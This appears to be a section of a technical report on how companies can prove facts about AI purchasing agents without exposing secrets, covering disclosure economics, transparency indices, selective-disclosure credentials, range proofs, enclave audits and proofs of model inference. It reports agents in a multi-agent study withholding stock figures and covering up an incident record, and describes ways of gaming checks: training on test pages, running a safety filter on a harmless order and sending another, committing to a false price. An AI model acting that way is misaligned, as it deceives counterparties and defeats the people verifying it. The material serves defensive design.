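A competitor who reads the evidence can learn more from the configuration of a better agent, so a fixed cost describes this case poorly. Suppose instead that the competitor can take away a fixed share of the agent's value, and that quality is evenly spread, as before.

If the share lost on disclosure is 40%, a discloser of quality *x* keeps 0.6*x*. A silent group whose best member has quality *x* is worth only 0.5*x* on average, so that member always gains by disclosing, and the market unravels towards full disclosure. If the share is 60%, even a perfect agent keeps only 0.4 after disclosure, while buyers would pay 0.5 for an agent when all are silent, so everyone can stay silent. Full disclosure is also stable if buyers assume the worst about silent agents, but the selection rule that Bertomeu and colleagues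 use favours the silent outcome.

A small increase in what rivals can copy may move a market from full disclosure to none. Bertomeu and colleagues note that the loss from disclosure depends on how easily rivals can replicate a technology and whether customers are free to leave. Disclosure can help a company with a strong lead, because it may discourage others from competing. A company could show its evidence only to suppliers that do not sell agents, or agree with the other side on what each will show.

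Bargaining gives a company another reason to withhold evidence, even from a supplier that never competes with it. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies a buyer who can prove what a product is worth to it before the seller names a price. If the company proves that it would pay $12,000 for the storage renewal, the supplier can charge $12,000. The company then gains nothing from the deal, so it has no reason to provide the proof.

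Partial proof can leave both sides better off. Suppose customers' valuations of a service are spread evenly from zero to $12,000, and serving one more customer costs the supplier almost nothing. Without evidence, the supplier's best price is $6,000, and half the customers do not buy. If a customer can prove that its valuation is no more than $6,000, the best price for that customer falls to $3,000. Customers who value the service between $3,000 and $6,000 now buy it, and the supplier earns extra revenue. Customers with valuations above $6,000 cannot provide the proof and still pay $6,000.

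Ali and colleagues prove that outcomes in such settings can range from silence to full disclosure. Some of these outcomes leave the customer worse off than if it could prove nothing. The theory therefore explains why a company might hide its spending limit, but it cannot predict how much a particular company will reveal.

### How much developers disclose

The AI Agent Index covered eight kinds of safety information for each of 30 agents at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Developers published capability test results for nine agents, but often without matching safety results. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while products from Moonshot AI and Manus had information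 in one.

Some companies disclose that a test took place but not what it found. HubSpot named the firm that tried to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues sent developers their entries to correct, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

In their index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 model developers on 100 items. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, but six developers assessed in both years also lost points. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

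The two surveys' findings on companies that sell to businesses appear to conflict. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, four such developers earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the data, labour and computing behind their models. This would fit the idea that business customers ask for evidence and get it. In the AI Agent Index, however, agents for businesses were missing the largest share of safety information, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

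The surveys cover different products and facts, which may explain the contrast. Business suppliers may also give customers unpublished documents. Neither survey measures this private disclosure, so asking might reveal more than the scores suggest. Wan and colleagues report that five large developers in the same industry group, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

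### What withholding costs

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents must work together while each keeps its own information private. The researchers, from Salesforce and four universities, had each agent act for a different person or organisation and gave it a separate computing environment with its own documents, tools and passwords. The agents could communicate only through a message service. They ran on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

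The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. The agents shared a goal in some scenarios, such as legal work, and had opposing interests in others, such as contract negotiations. The researchers scored the final result and checked each agent's messages against what it held and its own side's instructions.

In 73 of the 175 valid agreements from the contract negotiations, other terms could have made at least one side better off without hurting the other. Private information probably contributed, because neither agent could see what the other side valued. But it was not the only cause, since one seller's agent accepted the buyer's first offer even though its own files listed a better option.

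In one sale, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents. The merchant's agent had 40 in its warehouse but maintained that only two were available and that more would take 18 days. The shopper's agent noticed that a public shipping board contradicted this and asked for the stock figures. The merchant's agent refused, and the shopper's agent gave up. An order for all eight would have met both sides' rules, so withholding the figures lost the merchant a sale.

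A security exercise went wrong in a similar way when the agent in charge of the response withheld a record that would have identified the source of the incident. It then reported a fault in a content-delivery network, while the forensic agent reported misuse of an access token. The researchers had privately instructed agents such as this one to cover something up, so the example shows what withholding can do but not how often real organisations do it.

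Missing access had an even larger effect. On one task in a business records system, agents scored 0.12 when none of them had the necessary access and 0.95 when one did. This gap measures the value of a capable partner, so not all of it should be attributed to secrecy. Shekkizhar and colleagues also caution that their study shows which failures occur, not how often. It did not run the same tasks with and without disclosure, so the harm from withholding alone remains unmeasured.

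More disclosure would not have solved every problem. The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents also revealed too much. Buyers' agents repeatedly disclosed their private spending policies to sellers, and other agents pasted whole files into messages when the recipient needed only one fact.

In a dispute over a service outage, the vendor's agent and the client's agent both filed a $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. The vendor's agent scored only four out of ten for its conduct, because it had told the client what caused the outage, against its instructions. The settlement required the vendor to acknowledge the outage but did not require an explanation.

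## Can a fact be proved without showing the record behind it?

The recipient of a record often needs only one fact from it. For example, the cloud supplier may need to know that an auditor has approved the renewal agent's model, but not which model it is. Selective disclosure lets the company show some facts in a signed record and hide the rest. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can also prove something about a hidden fact, such as that an order is under a cap, without revealing the fact itself.

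### Signing many facts and showing a few

Suppose an auditor examines the renewal agent and signs a credential with five facts: the company's name, the model, the model's host, the tool list and the spending limit. With an ordinary signature over the whole text, the supplier has to see all five facts to check it. Salted hashes avoid this:

1. For each fact, the auditor generates a long random number, called a salt, and hashes it together with the fact.
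2. The auditor signs the list of five hashes and gives it to the company with the facts and salts.
3. The agent sends the supplier the signed list, along with the company's name and the salt for that fact.
4. The supplier checks the signature, hashes the name with its salt and looks for the result in the list.

Without salts, the supplier could hash the names of all the well-known models and see which one matched. In November 2025, the IETF published a standard for this method, Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens (SD-JWT). It recommends at least 128 random bits per salt and requires a new salt for every fact. It also recommends adding decoy hashes where the length of the list would reveal something. For example, if only agents that handle medical records have a sixth fact, the supplier can tell from a list of six hashes that this agent handles them. The issuer must leave visible whatever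 the supplier needs to check the credential's validity, such as its expiry date.

Anyone who receives such a credential can remove some of the disclosed facts and pass it on with its signature still valid. A procurement firm could remove the spending limit this way. The supplier can prevent this by requiring the agent to sign the exact selection of facts with its own key.

A harder problem is that the agent shows the same signature and hashes every time. If it asks five suppliers for quotes without naming the company, the suppliers can compare what they received and see that one buyer approached them all. The auditor can issue a batch of credentials with different salts and keys, so the agent can use a new one for each supplier. But the auditor may keep a record of the batch, and a supplier could then find out who presented a credential by sending it to the auditor. According to the standard,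 no method based on salted hashes can prevent this.

### Signatures that prevent linking

*The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative named after its inventors, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. The auditor signs the whole list of facts with one short signature, which the agent never shows. For each supplier, the agent creates a new zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid signature from the auditor on a list containing the facts it discloses. Two proofs from the same credential look like unrelated random data, even to the auditor.

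| | Salted hashes (SD-JWT) | BBS signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Can two suppliers link presentations of one credential? | Yes | Not from the proofs |
| Can the auditor and a supplier do so together? | Yes | Not from the proofs |
| Can the agent answer a new question about a hidden number? | No, the auditor must have signed the answer in advance | Yes, with an added range proof |
| What could a powerful quantum computer do? | Depends on the signature method, which the auditor can replace | Forge credentials, but not uncover hidden facts |
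| Status | IETF standard | Draft |

The third row matters for spending limits. With salted hashes, the auditor has to anticipate each question and sign an answer, such as "may spend at least $5,000: yes". *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) starts with a similar example, an identity credential with separate entries for being over 18, over 21 and over 65.

The disclosed facts can still link two presentations. Slamanig (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, points out that a holder is anonymous only among those who could have shown the same facts. If the agent reveals a tool list that no other company uses, the suppliers can recognise the agent regardless of the signature method. Unlinkable proofs also add little privacy if the agent has to name its company, as it does when it places an order.

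Zhou's agent certificate contains a single hash of the tool list. Zhou also tested a version that uses BBS+, a close relative of BBS. With this version, an agent can prove that its model is on an approved list without revealing which model it uses. Creating the proof took 14.7 milliseconds. Checking it took 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as checking an ordinary signature.

The main obstacle may be adoption. Slamanig notes that credentials with these privacy properties are still not widely used after around 25 years of research, partly because they are hard to fit into existing systems. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) describes a way to use credentials with ordinary signatures. The issuer changes nothing, and the holder's device creates a zero-knowledge proof that it has a validly signed credential. A modern phone can do this in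 under two seconds, but the proof is a few hundred kilobytes in size.

Work on agents has mostly started with salted hashes. *SD Agent*, an individual IETF draft since replaced by a newer one, applies SD-JWT to A2A agent cards, which otherwise show every capability to anyone who reads them. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* uses layers of SD-JWTs to show that an agent's purchase was within the authority a person gave it. Mastercard released the draft specification with a first implementation in March 2026.

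### An order of $7,200 under a cap of $10,000

Suppose the company's insurer covers its agent's orders up to $10,000 each. The agent has negotiated a price of $7,200, which the company wants to keep confidential. The insurer needs to know that the order is under the cap, but not by how much.

The agent first commits to the price, which fixes the number without revealing it. A common method is the Pedersen commitment:

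*C* = *vG* + *rH*

- *v* is the hidden value, here 7,200.
- *r* is a secret random number that disguises *v*.
- *G* and *H* are two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together. *vG* means *G* added to itself *v* times.
- *C* is the commitment, which is also a point on the curve.

Because *r* is random, *C* could contain any price, and no amount of computing power would reveal which. The company cannot later open *C* as a different price unless it can work out which multiple of *G* gives *H*. Nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer if whoever set up the system chose *G* and *H* independently.

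Commitments can be added and subtracted like the numbers inside them, which makes the check possible:

1. The agent sends *C* to the insurer.
2. The insurer computes *D* = 10,000*G* − *C*. This equals 2,800*G* − *rH*, so *D* is a commitment to 2,800, the gap between the order and the cap. The insurer cannot see the 2,800, but it knows that *D* contains the difference because it did the subtraction itself.
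3. The agent sends a range proof, which shows that the number in *D* lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. It sends another for the number in *C*.
4. The insurer checks both proofs and accepts the order as covered.

The upper limit rules out negative numbers. Arithmetic with these points wraps around, like hours on a clock, at a prime number *q* with more than 70 digits. If the order were $12,000, the difference of −2,000 would become *q* − 2,000, which is too large to fit in 32 bits. Without the second proof, an agent could commit to an order of −$5,000, which would leave an acceptable difference of 15,000.

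#### How a range proof works

A range proof builds on a method by Claus Schnorr for showing that one knows a secret number. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives an example with small numbers, where every result is the remainder after division by 23. The secret is 7, and the public value is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

1. The prover picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
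2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 5.
3. The prover computes 3 + 5 × 7 = 38. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so the prover subtracts 33 and sends 5.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁵ equals 8 × 13⁵. Both leave 9, so the proof passes.

With numbers of realistic size, a prover who does not know the secret has practically no chance of answering an unpredictable challenge. The exchange still reveals nothing about the secret, because anyone can fake a convincing transcript without knowing it, by choosing the challenge and answer first and then working out the opening message from them.

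To prove that 2,800 is in range, the agent writes it in binary as 101011110000, adds zeros at the front to make 32 digits and commits to each digit separately. It must show that every digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. For each digit it supplies two Schnorr exchanges, one for "this is a 0" and one for "this is a 1". The exchange for the digit's actual value is genuine and the other is fake. The agent can't fake both, because the two challenges must add up to a number it doesn't control. The insurer then multiplies the digit commitments by 1, 2, 4 and so on, adds them up and checks that the total equals *D*.

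The agent's software can compute each challenge as a hash of the messages so far, so the insurer does not have to be online to send them. If that hash also covers the order number and a random number from the insurer, the proof will fail for any other order or request. A newer method called Bulletproofs proves the same thing as the digit-by-digit version with a much shorter proof.

### A gateway for proofs between agents

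In August 2026 Gopalakrishna presented a working gateway that checks such proofs before one agent acts on another's claim. A governance team signs each rule, such as a cap. For every request, the gateway issues a random number, and proving software running next to the private data returns a commitment and a proof. The gateway checks them, records the result in a hash-chained log and sends the requesting agent only whether the rule is met. The gateway contains no language model, so an attacker cannot use persuasive text to make it accept a false claim.

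In the main example, a trading agent proves that a client's $7.35 million order is under a $10 million cap. On one virtual processor, a 32-bit Bulletproofs range proof took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to check, and its size was 608 bytes. A digit-by-digit proof took about three quarters of a second to create and about as long to check, partly because the code was written in Python, and its size was 28 kilobytes. These figures are for one range statement, but a cap needs two, so Gopalakrishna's Bulletproofs version would take roughly twice as long. That is still short compared with the seconds a language model may take to answer.

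Several statements can share one proof. A combined proof of sixteen 64-bit statements took up 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 bytes for separate proofs, and checking it took 13.7 milliseconds instead of 28.5. Combining them saves the agent very little work, because making the combined proof took about 173 milliseconds and making sixteen separate proofs would take about 184 milliseconds at the measured speed. The log also becomes less detailed, because it records one check instead of sixteen. A combined proof therefore suits a daily report to the insurer better than a decision about a single order.

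#### The adversarial tests

Gopalakrishna ran eleven experiments, most of them attempts to cheat, and all gave the intended result. The honest proving software would not produce a proof for an order of $12.5 million. The gateway rejected proofs in which someone had flipped one bit or swapped two commitments. It also rejected valid proofs that an attacker reused for another request or under a newer version of the rule. It would not register a cap that the governance team had not signed, and it detected an edited log entry. In another experiment, a dishonest prover committed to a "digit" of 2 and failed in all 2,000 random attempts to forge the proof that it was 0 or 1.

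Further tests sent orders through MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. Neither protocol has a field for a proof, so Gopalakrishna defined one. The receiving server rejected an order that arrived without a proof. This is essential because a proof requirement is useless if the agent can reach the same service by another route.

Gopalakrishna rightly treats the forgery attempts as a check on the code and relies on earlier mathematical work for security, since 2,000 random guesses reveal almost nothing about what a skilled attacker could do. The tests reveal more about the parts around the mathematics, such as whether the gateway ties a proof to one order. An older proposal, *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), also uses zero-knowledge proofs to enforce rules on agents, for example that an analyst's agent may log only data below a certain level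 of secrecy. Gopalakrishna, who measured proving times on running code, reports that the Aegis evaluation drew its times from a statistical model.

The gateway is mainly meant for a single organisation whose departments should not see all of each other's data. Gopalakrishna argues that the proofs would be identical between organisations but leaves identity and legal arrangements out of scope. Those arrangements determine whether the insurer could use the system. If the company ran the gateway and signed the caps, the insurer would have to trust the company's word that a proof had passed. The insurer would do better to check the proofs itself, which requires no secret information, and to sign the caps jointly with the company.

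This approach works only for rules that can be stated precisely, such as a limit, a list of permitted values or a combination of the two. It cannot prove that an agent's message to a client was appropriate, because that requires someone to read the message and judge it.

### When the committed number is wrong

A range proof shows that the number inside the commitment falls within a range, but not that the number matches the real record. If the real order was for $14,000, the agent can commit to $7,200 instead and correctly prove that 7,200 is below 10,000. Every step of the insurer's check will pass. Gopalakrishna regards this gap, more than speed, as the main limit on such proofs.

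One remedy is for the keeper of the record to vouch for the number. Gopalakrishna prefers to put the proving software next to the system that holds the record and have that system sign the commitment. Alternatively, the system can give the agent the number with a signature that ties the number to the commitment. For the insurer, the obvious signer is the supplier, which knows what it charged. If the supplier signs the commitment when it accepts the order, the company cannot later substitute a lower price without the supplier's help.

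BBS signatures make this convenient. In Bormann's design, an issuer signs a number as one of the facts in a credential. At each presentation, the holder makes a fresh commitment, proves that it contains the signed number and adds a range proof. The supplier could therefore sign the price once, and the company could prove different things about it to its insurer and its bank without giving them a common value to compare. Bormann's example shows that a credential is still valid without revealing its expiry date. The design is still a draft. Its first version specified a digit-by-digit range proof, but the July 2026 version, Bormann's *JWP-BBS*, leaves the method open.

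#### Linking the proof to an enclave

Sometimes no outside party knows the number. If the insurer wants proof that the agent's total spending this month is under a limit, the figure exists only in the company's accounts. Gopalakrishna proposes that a program in an enclave read the figure and make the proof, and that the enclave's signed report and the proof refer to each other:

1. The gateway issues one random number for the whole request.
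2. The program reads the figure and commits to it. The enclave's report then includes a hash of the commitment, the rule and its version, the action in question and the random number.
3. The program hashes the report and includes the result in the calculation of the proof's challenges.
4. The gateway checks the report, compares the program's measurement with an approved one, and checks the random number, the hash and the proof.

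Step 2 prevents the company from attaching a genuine report to a different commitment, and step 3 prevents it from attaching a valid proof to a different report. The governance team signs the measurement of the approved program as well as the cap, so a compromised agent cannot nominate a program of its own.

Gopalakrishna tested this only against a mock authority, software that imitates the chip maker but signs with a key anyone can derive. The tests show that the steps work together and that the gateway rejects mismatched parts. They provide no evidence about security on real hardware. They also exposed a fault in an early version, in which the proving software always tied its proofs to a report but the gateway expected this only if someone had registered an approved measurement. If nobody had, every proof failed. Two organisations that upgrade at different times could run into the same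 problem.

Real hardware would also add a report of several kilobytes to each small proof, and it is unknown how much longer checking would take. Every new build of the program would need a newly signed measurement.

An enclave report identifies the program that made the commitment, but not the data the program received. Some enclaves have no network connection of their own and get everything through the company's server, which could supply false figures. Gopalakrishna proposes that the program open an encrypted connection to the accounting system from inside the enclave. The measured code would specify which system to accept, so the server could delay the data but not change it. Gopalakrishna has specified this connection but not built it.

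Even a perfect connection to the accounts will pass on a false entry. If an employee enters a $14,000 order as $7,200, the enclave will read $7,200 and the proof will pass. A number signed by the supplier is better evidence where one exists, because the supplier would have to take part in the lie.

### What the answers and hashes still reveal

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only its answer, but several answers together can expose the hidden data. *McFIL* (2023) presents a tool for measuring such leaks and compares a range proof to the millionaires' problem, in which two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. One comparison reveals little, but if one of them could repeat it with any amount, they would soon learn the other's wealth.

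The insurer could do this with the $7,200 order if it could choose the cap. Once it knows that the price is at most $10,000, it asks for a proof that the price is at most $5,000. The agent cannot provide one, so the insurer learns that the price is above $5,000. The agent can then provide a proof for $7,500 but not for $6,250, so after three questions the insurer knows that the price is between $6,251 and $7,500. Each further question halves the remaining range. Finding a whole-dollar price below the original cap takes at most 14 questions, and finding any 32-bit number takes at most 32.

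Better cryptography cannot prevent this, because every answer is true and the insurer is entitled to read it. The company has to control the questions by agreeing on the cap in advance, having both sides sign it, and setting the proving software to answer once per order. Gopalakrishna's signed rules stop an agent from choosing a lenient cap. They would also stop a relying party from trying one cap after another, as long as that party cannot sign new rules alone.

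#### Guessing what a hash contains

Otsuka and colleagues list the hash of the system prompt as a typical way to identify an agent. A plain hash hides a long, original prompt well, but many prompts are easy to guess. Suppose the company uses a published template for purchasing agents and changes only one sentence: "Never pay more than $12,000." The supplier can hash the same template with every amount from $1 to $20,000. This takes an ordinary laptop less than a second, and the matching hash reveals the company's limit.

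The company can prevent this by hashing the prompt together with a secret random salt of at least 128 bits. The supplier then can't test its guesses against the hash, but it also can't check for itself that the hash belongs to an approved prompt. An auditor who has seen both the prompt and the salt can confirm this by signing the salted hash.

#### Recognising an agent by its hash

A hash that stays the same from one transaction to the next works like a name. If the agent shows two suppliers the same prompt hash, they can tell that it probably belongs to the same customer, even if it used different accounts. When the hash changes, they learn that the company has updated its instructions, and when, which might be revealing if it happens the day after a supplier raises its prices. Zhou's hash of the tool list has the same weakness. Salting does not help if the company reuses the same salt.

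To avoid both leaks, the agent can make a new commitment to the prompt's hash for each session and prove that the commitment contains a value the auditor signed. The sessions then have nothing in common, and updates stay hidden as long as the auditor has approved the new prompt. Any other facts the agent discloses must not identify it either.

The supplier may object to this, because it wanted to use the hash to notice changes. A compromise is to use a different secret salt for each supplier and keep it constant. Each supplier can then see when the agent's instructions change, but two suppliers cannot match their records. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) addresses a similar need for BBS credentials, because some relying parties have to recognise a returning holder.

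Traffic can reveal information even if every value stays hidden. The gateway's operator sees which agent requested which check and when, and Gopalakrishna notes that a burst of checks against a trading cap shows that someone is trading. The company could send its checks in fixed batches or mix in dummy requests, but this would add delay or computation. Gopalakrishna did not test either measure.

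## Can a test result be proved without revealing the model or the test?

Nobody can write a precise rule that shows whether the renewal agent will obey an instruction hidden in a web page, so someone has to test it. Suppose an outside laboratory has 500 web pages with hidden instructions and a program that counts how often an agent obeys them. The company will not share its model or system prompt, and the laboratory will not share the pages, because the company could train the agent to pass on those pages while leaving it just as likely to obey hidden instructions on others. The supplier wants a score it can trust without seeing either side's material.

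An enclave can take the company's model and the tester's questions, run the test, and release only the score. Or the company can run the test itself and supply a zero-knowledge proof that the model it committed to gave the scored answers. The proof removes the need to trust a chip maker, but it takes far more computing, and the company has to see the questions.

### Running the test in an enclave

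Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a version of the enclave method at the University of Cambridge. It works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from published software, creates a key pair and reports its measurements together with the public key.
2. The company and the laboratory each check this report. The company then encrypts its model so that only this enclave can read it, and the laboratory does the same with its questions and scoring program.
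3. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the scoring program in a sandbox, a restricted area from which the program cannot alter the earlier hashes.
4. The program outputs one overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. The enclave publishes the statement in a transparency log.

The single score in step 4 also protects the company, because a program that could print anything could print the model's weights.

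The supplier wants a score for an agent, but the published design hashes only a model, so the company would also have to load the system prompt and tools. The enclave's report does not cover outside services, so the laboratory would probably have to supply mock versions of any tools that call them.

Schnabl and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic requests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000.

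The enclave was thus about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU, since the same number of processor cores produced only 2.04 tokens per second without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect inference on GPUs that support enclaves to cost about five times as much as ordinary inference. Other researchers measured only small losses on Nvidia's H100, which suggests the cost could be even lower.

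To fit the model into memory, the researchers stored its weights at 4-bit precision. The 4-bit version scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, against 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could read at once. The enclave can itself compress the model and sign a statement that the small model came from the large one. That statement does not show how well the small model performs, and the gap in scores is a good reason to test the version the company will deploy.

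Both sides also depend on the hardware to keep the model and the test secret. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' enclaves, so that the supplier can choose which maker to trust. This makes the score harder to forge, but it also makes the model and the test easier to steal, because breaking any one enclave is enough to leak them.

Companies are starting to adopt the necessary equipment, mainly to keep users' prompts private. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing such a service. Enclave-based providers carry at most 0.5% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a large reseller of model access. OpenRouter recently disconnected three providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. One of these providers apparently runs only enclave-based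 services. A stolen secret does not show where it leaked, but neither the company nor the laboratory should hand over its material just because a provider says it uses an enclave.

### Proving the answers without an enclave

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of the cryptographic method. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover.

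1. The company converts its model into a fixed series of arithmetic steps and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the test in the normal way and saves the questions and answers.
3. For each answer, it creates a proof that a model with this hash turns this question into this answer.
4. It can add a final proof that all the others are valid and that the score follows from them.

Step 4 protects the company by showing outsiders only the score. Without it, they would see every answer and could use the answers to train a copy of the model. But showing only the score can also hide a weakness. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model whose high average conceals much worse results for some groups.

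With this method, the company still sees the questions, because it needs them to run its model. The laboratory can demand the hash of the weights before it sends the questions, so that the company cannot retrain the model on them before running the test. But the laboratory can't reliably reuse the questions, because the company could train its next model on them. Other cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted data, and could hide both the model and the questions. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown from these methods at 100 to 10,000 times.

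#### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A checker can test a claimed product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose the company claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where the rows are:

- *A*: (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- *B*: (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- *C*: (19, 22) and (43, 50)

After the company has fixed *C*, the checker picks a column of two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying *B* by this column gives (17, 23), and multiplying *A* by that gives (63, 143). Multiplying *C* by the random column also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the company had changed the 50 in *C* to 51, the last result would have been (63, 145).

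Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns each takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while checking a claimed product takes three million. If the checker draws its random numbers from two billion possible values and does the arithmetic modulo a prime of that size, a false product passes at most about once in two billion attempts. Several proof systems use a related method, sumcheck, which works from a commitment to the weights, so the checker never needs the weights.

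These proofs need arithmetic that gives exactly the same result on any hardware, so the company has to convert its model from rounded decimals to whole numbers, and the score is for the converted model rather than the original.

#### Cost compared with ordinary inference

The computing resources needed for such proofs have fallen quickly. In 2024 South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one output of a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, and the prover's key file took up 219 gigabytes. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are used for each token. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* presented a system that proves every token of a reply.

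| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Multiple of ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 48 seconds | 183 kB | 249 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 41–50 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 3.7 minutes | 18.8 MB per request | 72–94 |

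The zkLLM time comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). The proof size comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured a proving time of 388 seconds for a model of the same size, so a proving time means little without its test conditions. The baseline for FlashProve's multiple is a fast commercial-style server, while the baseline for Sable's is Solberg's own software for running the converted model.

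Only FlashProve is meant to hide the weights of a large current model. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve's provider must first spend about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that this commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A client needs about 17 seconds to check a proof on 24 processor threads. The developers used a proof assistant to verify the protocol's security, but they do not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match exactly.

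Converting the models had a modest effect on their answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

Proving a single test is practical. At FlashProve's speed, proving 500 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each would take one GPU about 78 minutes and produce about 9.4 gigabytes of proofs. Proving every reply after deployment, however, would multiply the company's computing bill by 70 or more. At least one start-up expects a market for such proofs. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, with early results from a single GPU.

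#### Proving only a sample

A provider can save work by committing to the whole computation and proving only random parts of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divided one run of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into 163 chunks and proved five. Committing and proving took 21 minutes on ordinary processors, and checking took 46 seconds. But the run itself, in whole-number arithmetic on a single thread, took about 13 hours. A sample of five can expose a wholesale swap but would usually miss a small change. It would include an altered chunk about 97% of the time if a cheat altered half of them, but only about 3% of the time if a cheat altered one.

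*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses samples, but checks them against the provider's normal arithmetic within a margin for rounding, so the provider does not have to convert its model. The system is the work of an independent researcher, not Anthropic. At its default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even the stricter limit is loose for a purchasing agent, because a single token can change the price on an order.

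Song's fastest version took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet finished the argument that this version is zero-knowledge.

### What each method ties together

| Method | What a valid result links | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Model, questions, scoring program and score, and later each prompt and reply | The agent's tools and standing instructions, unless the company loads them too |
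| South and colleagues' proofs | Weights, each input and each output | Anything the agent does with the output |
| FlashProve | Weights, a stretch of text and, by default, the single most likely next token | Random choice between tokens, and whether someone cut the reply short |
| Sable | Weights, prompt, random seed, every token and the stopping point | The original model before conversion |
| FlashProve-Next | Weights, hidden instructions, rule for choosing tokens and visible reply, within the tolerance | Whether tools returned true results |

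FlashProve's default setting is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is one token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. A test of the renewal agent would be harder to prove, because the agent reads pages, calls tools and acts on the results. The proof would have to link each model call to the next and show that the scoring program received the real outcome.

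#### Proving that a safety filter ran

Many agents have a separate safety filter, often a small model that checks each message before the agent sends it. A proof about the agent's main model does not cover this filter. The first version of FlashProve-Next excludes outside classifiers, but Song notes that a provider could commit to one as a separate model.

The supplier can rely on such a proof only if it contains the verdict, the filter's hash and a hash of the text that the filter examined. The supplier hashes the order it received and checks that the result matches the hash of the examined text. Without this check, the company could run the filter on a harmless order and send a different one. As with proofs of a spending cap, the supplier must also reject orders that arrive without a proof.

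An enclave can do this with less computation. The company puts the filter and a signing key in the enclave. The key never leaves the enclave, and the measured program signs an order only after the filter approves it. The supplier then checks only an enclave report and a signature. In both cases, the supplier learns that the filter approved the order, but the filter may have been wrong.

Proving a small filter should take less time than proving the agent's model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates that proving the main steps of processing 512 tokens takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

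### From a test score to a deployed agent

A genuine score may not apply to the agent that sends the order, because the company may deploy something other than what it tested. Schnabl and colleagues address this with a second enclave, which fetches the signed score from the log and runs a model only if its hash matches that of the tested model. It then signs each reply together with the hash of the model and the score, so the supplier can check that every order came from the tested model.

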